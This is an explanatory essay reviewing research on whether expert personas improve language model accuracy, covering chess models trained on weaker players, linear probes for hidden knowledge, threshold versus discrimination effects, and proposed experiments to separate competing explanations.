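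A model's default answer may already combine the views of many writers. If so, asking it to answer as a typical expert could replace the combined view of a large crowd with that of a smaller group. Whether that helps depends on how much more accurate the experts are and how many mistakes they share.

Models can also combine facts when no single writer knew all of them. If one writer knows who founded a company and another knows where she was born, a model could work out the birthplace of the company's founder. Abreu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2 on such facts, and it answered 34% of these combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but could not reliably connect them in a single step.

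### Chess models and their teachers

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how well a model would play chess if it had learned only from human games. Chess is useful here because the players, who correspond to the writers of ordinary text, have numerical skill ratings. Under the common Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

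Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict moves in online games, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, higher than any player they had learned from.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake. If their mistakes differ, the most popular move avoids many of them. At low temperature, the first model chose the best move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1.

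However, the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The better players' moves also varied less, so the vote could improve on them less. Zhang and colleagues say their result isn't evidence that models can find solutions human experts couldn't.

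So the missing-knowledge explanation is false for the first two models, but it could be true for the third. If someone asked that model to play like a grandmaster, it would have no grandmasters' games to draw on.

Other chess models take the player's rating as an input, which closely parallels a persona prompt. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, with both players' ratings attached. They set its rating input to 2500, roughly grandmaster level, and had it always choose the most likely move. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed like a player rated 2260.

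They then added a search that tried out possible continuations, using Allie's own estimates of who was winning. Against the same class of opponents, Allie now performed at 2528. It had learned those estimates from human games too, so the added strength came from more computation rather than a new source of chess knowledge. The stated rating alone hadn't produced that strength, but this failure would have been poor evidence that Allie had reached its limit.

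A model can also infer a rating that nobody states. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model on 16 million games without telling it the players' ratings. From its internal activations, a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Karvonen then took the average difference in activations between strong and weak players' games, and added it to the model's activations or subtracted it while the model played a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish:

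| Starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The figures are win rates, with a draw counting as half a win. In normal games, adding skill helped only a little, and the true gain may be smaller because Karvonen reports the best of several settings. Adding skill helped much more after random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of those games as the work of weak players, so the model was probably predicting the bad moves such players would make.

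As with persona prompts, the signal of skill helped most where the context had led the model to predict poor work. The average player in Karvonen's data was rated about 1690, above the model's own level, so the games contained better chess than the model could produce. In normal games, the model seems to have been limited by what it had learned, not by the skill of the players in its data.

Putting a rating in the prompt works only if the model has learned to connect ratings with moves. *ChessGPT* (2023) describes a language model whose move scores barely changed with the rating in the prompt, perhaps because it had learned an average way of playing. In *UniMaia*, by contrast, Siu and Istead (2026) connected a chess network to a language model and trained the combination on prompts that described the players. Its moves shifted fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rose, but they measured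 how well it matched human moves, not how strongly it played.

A model that plays weakly may still have the knowledge to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of players at a given rating. They chose positions where it made a serious mistake at low ratings but found the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a piece was under threat, stayed about 96% accurate whatever the rating.

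Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layer only on the model's states at the highest rating, the share in the lowest band was still 80.0%. So the model's internal state must have contained the information needed for the better move even when the model was playing badly.

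The probes alone would be weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a threat without knowing how to answer it. The retraining also used moves that Maia-2 already found when set to its highest rating. The retraining therefore shows that a model imitating a weak player can know more than that player, but not that it knows more than the strongest players it learned from. Jiao and colleagues didn't test language models, which may handle a persona differently.

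### Adding facts instead of an identity

If a model lacks knowledge, supplying it should help where a persona doesn't. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave "privileged information" to models that grade other models' answers. This was material the answering models didn't see, such as a reference solution. On RewardBench, where the grader picks which of two answers people preferred, accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 82.1% to 88.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

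The prompt "You are an expert in geometry" contains no geometry, so it can help only if the model already has better knowledge to draw on. A worked solution supplies that knowledge, but should make little difference if the model already had it. A large gain from the solution and none from the persona would suggest that the model lacked the knowledge.

However, the extra information on RewardBench consisted of guidelines for rating answers, not facts about the subjects. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of the guidelines, based on examples that people had rated, and the researchers wrote the others. The guidelines gave the graders more information about what people wanted, much as the rules for weighing evidence may have helped the judges in the COVID-19 study. So the gain of more than six points isn't good evidence that the graders lacked knowledge of the subjects.

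The mathematics results are more relevant. Zhou and colleagues had models compare answers to Olympiad problems and measured the correlation between the models' ratings and those of human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full solution raised its correlation by 0.37, to 0.71. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached 0.60, so much of Claude's gain may have come from seeing the correct final answer.

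Hints had a similar effect on problem solving. Zhou and colleagues picked mathematics problems that two Gemini models almost never solved, and gave the models up to three hints based on the solutions but meant to leave out the final answer. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to more than 80%. The models could usually complete the solutions once they had the key ideas, but rarely came up with those ideas unaided.

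Even this doesn't establish the missing-knowledge explanation. A hint might prompt a model to use a method it had learned but failed to apply, which would be unexpressed knowledge. A solution might also supply steps the model could have worked out with more time. And a model that can't solve an Olympiad problem may still know far more mathematics than a typical writer, who can't solve it either. The explanation requires the model to know no more than that writer, so testing it requires measuring what both know.

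The contrast with personas also comes from comparing different studies. A proper comparison would give the same grader the same questions with a persona, with the relevant facts, and with irrelevant facts of the same length.

### Results that no writer knew

By late 2026, models had found results that no writer knew. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning that the time multiplies with each fixed increase in the problem's size. In "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), Anthropic presented an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the assumption, as The New York Times reported in "How AI just blew up a key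 tenet of computer science" (2026). Lance Fortnow notes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

None of the existing writers had this algorithm, so voting among them would not have produced it. What writers already know is therefore not a general limit on what models can find, at least where someone can check the answer.

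The model more likely worked out the algorithm, perhaps after many failed attempts, than already knew it and needed only the right prompt. A model can make discoveries this way and still know no more than typical writers about, say, the history of a small town. The missing-knowledge explanation can therefore be true for only some questions, even with the same model.

Checking helps in two ways. During training, developers can reward an answer that a program confirms, even if no person would have given it. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human because the result of each game showed which moves had worked. While solving a problem, a model can also try many ideas and keep the one that passes the check.

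Neither method works as well for judgments that nobody can check, such as whether a law is just or a long-term plan is wise. Developers can still reward answers people prefer, but the model then learns the raters' mistakes along with their good judgment. Pooling opinions removes mistakes that differ from person to person but leaves or even strengthens those most people share. A persona can't fix this, because the model's idea of a wise judge comes largely from the same people.

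Some skill might carry over from questions with checkable answers. A model that has learned to find gaps in proofs may also be better at finding gaps in a political argument, and Joshi and colleagues found that training on true answers made a model more truthful about unrelated facts. But it would be hard to know how far this goes. If a model's answer about whether a law was just differed from nearly everyone's, the answer might be wrong, or it might reflect something they had missed. Without an answer key, we don't know how accurate the model or typical writers are, and raters would give the best marks to a model that predicted their own opinions.

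Some answers that can't be checked now can be checked later, such as a forecast of next year's inflation. Developers could use such forecasts to test whether a model's judgment is better than that of the people it learned from, though this won't work for questions whose answers can never be checked.

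## The model may know more than its answers show

Maia-2 contained the information needed for better chess moves even while it was playing badly. According to the unexpressed-knowledge explanation, language models likewise contain information that would improve their answers to ordinary questions but don't use it. Testing this requires measuring a model's knowledge without relying on what it writes, usually with a probe.

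### How a probe works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe turns one of these lists into a single score. The most common kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the set of weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers run many questions and answers through the model, record the hidden states, and label each answer as right or wrong. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until right answers tend to get high scores. They choose the best layer on a second set of questions and test the probe on a third.

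How well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that the most useful hidden state is the one at the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". When Mistral-7B answered trivia questions, a probe there had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token. The best score based on output probabilities had an AUC of 0.75.

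A probe can succeed by learning which questions are hard, without detecting what the model knows about the answer. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states. Across all questions, this usually worked about as well as using the model's own. The models tended to fail on the same questions, so a probe could do well just by spotting difficult ones. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The same overall pattern held for Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

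Probes also tend to be specific to the task they were trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The probes rarely did better than the model's own output probabilities, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. So there's little sign of a single "truth" signal that works for every kind of question.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

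A probe can't get credit for spotting hard questions if it only has to compare answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built this into their definition of knowledge. For each question, they take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one gets the higher score:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

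Each method of scoring answers has its own K, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores. An external score uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, while an internal score can also use the model's hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions per model. The questions asked who someone was married to, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, or who wrote a book. Each model answered every question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, which produced plausible wrong answers to compare. If a model never gave the dataset's correct answer, the researchers added it to the set.

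They compared the probe with three external scores:

- the probability that the model writes the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each question came with the correct answer and a wrong one the model had produced at a higher temperature. If they had included many questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers.

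One of the test questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" both count as right. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
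| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **0.375** | **0.25** | **0.625** | **1** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and K is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When the score is the model's probability of writing the answer, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two. The tie doesn't count, so K is 5/8. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1.

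However, the probe's highest score was only 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would classify all six answers as wrong. Its K is still perfect because K depends only on the order of the scores.

In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a significantly higher K than the best external score. The relative gap averaged 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well on Llama, which could often identify a right answer that it was unlikely to write.

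For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. But for 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

This is unlikely to be luck. The counts for the marriage questions imply roughly 200 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first.

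The wording of the answers might explain part of this result. In training, the right answers always matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. The probe may have partly learned to give higher scores to names that match the dataset's wording, which would favour the answers the researchers added. In the Volvo example, the dataset's answer was "Volvo Buses", and the probe scored it almost six times as high as "Volvo". A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show how much this matters, but Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe only with scores from the model.

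They also measured accuracy. The models' accuracy by default, D, averaged 21.2% over the three models. When the probe picked from the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for picking the answer the model was most likely to write. The probe's accuracy reached 32.0% when the list always included the right answer. So the accuracy of the internal readout, I, was either 2.5 or 10.8 points above D, but the larger gap requires someone who already knows the right answer to put it on the list.

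### Could a different prompt bring it out?

A model's failure to give the right answer in 1,000 tries doesn't show that no prompt would help, because all 1,000 tries used the same prompt, which asked for the answer "without any additional information". Gekhman and colleagues didn't test any personas, and they say that a carefully written instruction might have worked significantly better. Later studies suggest that a different prompt often would help when a model can reason before it answers.

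Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used the same four kinds of question, plus 1,000 from a harder set called SimpleQA Verified. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised that share for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

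Most of these questions asked for a single fact, so there was little to work out. To see why reasoning helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times. Its accuracy with a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other questions. In another test, they extracted the related facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest in the prompt. With reasoning switched off, these facts provided most of the benefit of reasoning.

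These results might help explain why personas barely improve answers. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. "Let me think." comes after the question, so the model can keep processing the question while it reads those words. "You are an expert in physics" usually comes before the question, so the model can't use those tokens to work on it. The persona also doesn't mention any facts related to the question. This explanation is a conjecture, because the study didn't test personas.

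Reasoning also helps more recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' outputs. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about 25% to 33%. In models built to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known without reasoning.

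The definitions exaggerate the gap between stored and known facts. A model counted as storing a fact if it succeeded on at least one of two tasks, but as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly. A model with the same independent 90% chance of success on every task and question would count as storing 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ = 66%. In practice, a model's successes on the same fact aren't independent, so the exaggeration is probably smaller.

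The evidence that reasoning helps is more convincing, because the same four-question rule applied with and without it. Rewording the questions made no detectable difference. A persona may be more like rewording than reasoning, which would fit its weak effect on accuracy.

### A model that always says yes

Sometimes unexpressed knowledge is very easy to bring out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one change in meaning, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

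Its internal scores were much more informative. The logit margin, here the model's score for YES minus its score for NO, had an AUC of 0.887. A probe reached 0.964 on logical structures absent from its training data.

Suppose the margin is usually around 5 for valid conclusions and around 3 for invalid ones. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it answers YES to everything. With a threshold of 4, it would get most of them right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 of their 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, though this relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

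Ordinary prompting can make the same correction. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised the model's accuracy to about 81%, mainly by stopping it from always saying yes. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to almost exactly on it, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893.

When the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. So in this experiment D was 50%, while E (the accuracy of the best method using outputs only) and I were both about 90%. The model's default answers expressed none of this knowledge, but letting it reason first brought the knowledge out without access to its internals.

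The gap between the probe and the margin also shrank in larger models, from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model was only 84.8% accurate when it could write freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading its answers from the margin instead, with a fitted threshold, gave 94.2% accuracy.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

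Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

| Regime | Logit margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks answers well | Ranks answers well | A better threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks answers well | Access to the model's internals |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

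The model that always said yes was mostly miscalibrated. Miscalibration and concealment both fit the explanation that knowledge is left unexpressed, but only concealment would make that knowledge hard to reach from outside. "Absent" means that the probe didn't find the knowledge, though it may still be there. The model could also reason its way to an answer that it couldn't reach in one step.

To test the method, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the model could not tell that it was wrong from the position alone. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance (0.5), so there was little knowledge to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model seemed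 to have worked out part of the answer, but not all of that information reached its output.

These tests used questions with a fixed choice of answers. When models write their own answers, a probe may just detect signs of a bad answer. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions, then predicted which were correct from ten visible features, such as length and whether the answer looked complete. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features had an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, so they were easy to identify without looking inside the model.

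This makes some earlier evidence less convincing, although a wrong name given in answer to a trivia question usually looks much like a right one. Orgad and colleagues had a probe choose from 30 of a model's answers to the same question, and accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error. The gains were large when the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Voting fails on such questions by definition, so almost any other method would look better.

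A bad threshold can't explain every failure either. A model that answers yes too readily will accept too many wrong answers, but its margins should still tend to be higher for right ones. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found cases where this order was reversed. He compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether German texts were written by people or by AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often favoured AI authorship more for the human texts, an error that moving the threshold wouldn't fix.

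Post-training made the models' answers on authorship less accurate on average, but it improved answers when Laubrock asked whether negated statements were true. Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training largely fixed that problem, so it can either widen or narrow the gap between the information a model stores and its answers.

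Larger commercial models can also have bad thresholds. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four of them whether chat messages came from a person or an AI. None identified more than 16% of the AI messages, even though two of the models had written them. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of only 0.20 to 0.34, so its ranking was also poor.

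### Remembering facts and checking logic

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. Their evidence supports this well for the logic problems they tested, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true for the facts that Gekhman and colleagues tested in 2025.

A better threshold wouldn't close the gap in that study, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Gekhman and colleagues also compared their probe with P(True), a measure very close to a logit margin. They calculated it from the model's scores for two letters, A for correct and B for incorrect, so it ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those scores. The probe still did better in all 12 tests.

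P(True) may have scored too low because it asked for a letter. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with letters, the margin sometimes ranked answers almost exactly backwards, and in one version the 4-billion-parameter model's AUC fell to 0.03. Letters can't have hurt P(True) that much, since it was the best of the three external scores, but asking for YES or NO might have narrowed the gap.

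The size of the models doesn't explain the disagreement. The gap between probe and margin had nearly vanished in an 8-billion-parameter model on logic, while models of 7 to 9 billion parameters still had a relative gap of 14% to 57% on facts. (The two figures aren't on the same scale.)

The tasks seem a more likely reason. A model checking a logical conclusion has everything it needs in the prompt, but a model asked who makes a bus has to retrieve the fact from memory, and retrieval might partly succeed without producing an answer. The results from Ashuach and colleagues fit this explanation, since a model's own hidden states helped predict its mistakes on facts but not in mathematics.

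So the two studies are compatible. On logic problems, the models' outputs contained nearly everything the probe could find. On obscure facts, the probe found more knowledge than three simple output scores did, although reasoning might have brought out much of it. Neither study tested a model larger than 9 billion parameters, and the logic and grid problems were synthetic. It isn't clear how far either result applies to the messier questions people usually ask.

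### Multiple-choice tests

Most of the large persona experiments used multiple-choice questions, so it would help to know how much unexpressed knowledge there is on those. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to choose the right option and compared their accuracy with the model's. This is a direct estimate of I minus D, in percentage points:

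| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (age stereotypes) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU science and technology | +0.2 | +0.2 |

On most of MMLU, the probe was hardly any better than the model's own answers. Zheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both tested personas on MMLU. If there was almost no unexpressed knowledge for a persona to bring out, it's not surprising that they found no gain. For small models on this kind of test, the ceiling explanation looks fairly good. A better probe might still find more unexpressed knowledge, since these could detect only information that a weighted sum of the hidden state reveals.

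The gap on TruthfulQA is much larger, at 20 points. A persona that made a model more likely to contradict popular beliefs might help. But some of the gap may exist because the probe learned that "no" is often right on this test, as Alpaca may have too.

Something similar may have happened on BBQ, which asks about people in short stories that often don't contain the answer. "Undetermined" was the right choice for about half the questions, but Llama picked it only 13% to 27% of the time on the two BBQ tests. A probe could gain a lot just by learning that this option is right more often than Llama picks it, which would be closer to correcting a bad threshold than to finding a hidden fact.

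Park and colleagues also changed the model's hidden state while it was answering, to make its choice follow the probe more closely. On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%. Most of the effect didn't come from directly raising the score of the right option's number, so the method probably did more than correct a threshold. When Qwen2.5-7B had to write its own answers to the same questions, the method raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

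The gap on TruthfulQA remains in larger models. Qwen3-14B's answers scored 71.6%, while a probe on its hidden states scored 85.8%. Park and colleagues report that their method also helped Qwen3-32B. The test requires access to hidden states, so only the companies that make the leading closed models can run it on them.

### Does a persona move the threshold or the ranking?

A persona might change how readily a model says yes, or it might make the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to decisions by language models, measures the two separately. If H is the share of right answers that the model accepts and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

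d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the answers apart, and a lower c means it answers yes more readily.

Suppose a model accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, so its d′ is 1 and its c is 0. If a persona raises these rates to 84% and 50%, d′ is still 1 but c falls to −0.5, so only the threshold has moved. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy falls slightly, from 69% to 67%. If the persona instead makes the model accept 84% of right answers but still only 31% of wrong ones, d′ rises to 1.5 and accuracy to 76.5%.

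As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published this measurement for expert personas. The closest study is *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, in which Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models different instructions about harmful requests. Some instructions were to refuse anything that might enable harm, and others were to answer directly when possible. The instructions changed the models' threshold for refusing much more than their ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to prioritise answering.

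That isn't very surprising, since some of the prompts included explicit instructions to refuse more, whereas "You are an expert in physics" includes no instruction to say yes or no more often. The evidence for the newest models is thin, because the study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Some persona results look like threshold shifts, such as those for emergency personas in medical triage and student personas that rated exam questions. The logit margins that Zhou, Liu and colleagues measured can't settle this, because the questions they used had no right answers to rank.

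If a persona moves only the threshold, its effect on accuracy depends on where the threshold was before. For the model that answered yes to all 1,200 conclusions, a persona that made it answer yes less readily could raise accuracy from 50% to about 81% without making it any better at logic. The same persona would lower the accuracy of a model whose threshold was already right. On multiple-choice questions with the options in random order, choosing option A more readily doesn't help, so a persona would have to improve the ranking to raise accuracy.

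## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Here are four invented models that have answered the same questions. Typical writers get 60% of these questions right, so W is 60%.

| Invented model | Default (D) | Best persona (P) | Best method using outputs only (E) | Best internal readout (I) | Persona effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 80% | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Model 2 | 60% | 60% | 61% | 61% | 0 |
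| Model 3 | 60% | 61% | 63% | 78% | +1 |
| Model 4 | 60% | 61% | 77% | 78% | +1 |

Model 1 already gives its best answers, and they're much better than a typical writer's. Model 2 also gives its best answers but has no more knowledge than typical writers, so the ceiling and missing-knowledge explanations are both true of it. Model 3 has better knowledge, but researchers can extract that knowledge only by reading the model's internal activations. Model 4 has as much knowledge as Model 3 but answers "yes" too readily, a fault that a few worked examples can mostly correct.

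The persona effect is zero or one point for all four models. Distinguishing a one-point effect from zero would take thousands of questions, and the result still wouldn't distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, or Model 3 from Model 4. Default accuracy doesn't help much either, because three of the models score 60%.

### Measuring everything on the same questions

The most direct experiment is to fill in a row of this table for a real model. Researchers would divide a large set of multiple-choice questions into three parts, using one to choose the best persona and the best output-only method, another to train a probe, and the last to score everything. Gekhman and colleagues split their questions in a similar way.

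Luz de Araujo and colleagues have already written a suitable set of personas, including both experts and controls with irrelevant details.

People would also have to answer the test questions, without looking anything up. The researchers should decide in advance whose accuracy counts as W, since forum users and textbook authors both write about medicine.

A row like Model 1's would support the ceiling explanation, and one like Model 2's would support the missing-knowledge explanation as well. A row like Model 3's or Model 4's would support the unexpressed-knowledge explanation.

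However, a probe can do well for the wrong reason. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.962. When they removed the premises, so that nothing in the text showed whether the conclusion followed, a probe still reached 0.817. Many of the invalid conclusions contained an added negation, which probably made them sound less plausible. When the invalid conclusions instead swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

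A persona experiment needs the same kind of control, a probe given the answers without the questions. It also needs a classifier given only the text, not the model's activations. In the logic experiment, a general-purpose text encoder reached only 0.642, so most of the probe's success depended on the model.

The answer threshold can also mislead researchers. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, and found that accuracy depended mainly on how far the threshold was from the right place. A threshold fitted for one wording could give only 63% to 75% accuracy with another. Adding a persona also changes the wording, so researchers should report P twice, once with the model's own threshold and once with a threshold fitted for that persona. If P is no higher with the persona than with the plain prompt when the threshold is fitted for each, the persona has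 only moved the threshold.

### Comparing base models with their post-trained versions

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine models, all of them post-trained. The models' developers also published the base versions, so researchers could run the same personas and questions on both. Testing a model family whose post-training stages are also published, such as OLMo-3, would show at which stage the persona effect changes.

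Suppose an expert persona raises a base model's accuracy from 60% to 72%. If the post-trained version scores 73% with or without the persona, post-training has probably already produced the gain that the persona gives the base model, as the ceiling explanation predicts. If the post-trained version scores 65% either way, it is leaving out knowledge that the base model could express, which supports the unexpressed-knowledge explanation.

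If the persona helps neither version, the result is harder to interpret, because both versions may lack the knowledge or the persona may be a poor way to bring it out. Measuring I in both would help tell these two possibilities apart.

The main difficulty is prompting both versions fairly. A base model might do better with "an expert in physics replies" only because the phrase signals that an answer comes next, as seems to have happened when GPT-3 was prompted as a masterful translator. The base model therefore needs a control prompt that says "Question:" and "Answer:" but mentions no expert.

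Post-trained models can be sensitive to the prompt format too. When Villuri and colleagues gave the post-trained Qwen3-0.6B a prompt designed for its base version, the AUC of its logit margin fell to 0.60. The 4-billion-parameter model still had an AUC of 0.981 after the same change. Researchers should therefore try several formats with each version and choose the best one on separate questions.

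Researchers should also check the threshold for answering yes in both the base and post-trained versions of a model before attributing a fault to post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered yes to nearly everything, while the base version of the 4-billion-parameter model had a well-placed threshold and scored 91.4%. So at least in this family, the tendency to answer yes came from small model size rather than post-training.

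### Adding an identity, a procedure or the missing facts

Suppose the question is whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely start the antibiotic metronidazole at the usual doses. Researchers could add several things to the prompt:

| What the prompt adds | Example |
|---|---|
| An identity | "You are an expert in pharmacology" |
| A procedure | "Explain what each drug does in the body before you answer" |
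| The missing fact | "Metronidazole slows the breakdown of warfarin" |
| An unrelated fact | "Metformin lowers blood sugar" |

The experiments would add an expert identity, a procedure and the missing fact to the prompt, separately and in every combination, for a total of eight prompts including the plain one. The combinations are needed because an expert persona might help only when the model also has the facts. Detecting that kind of effect takes about twice as many questions as a simple comparison, because it is a difference between two differences and includes the noise of both.

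Beforehand, the researchers would ask the model for each fact directly, such as how metronidazole affects warfarin. If the model reliably states the fact but gets the patient's case wrong, it has knowledge it isn't using. In that case, if the unexpressed-knowledge explanation is right, the procedure should help even if the identity doesn't. If the model can't state the fact, and only supplying it helps, the knowledge is probably missing.

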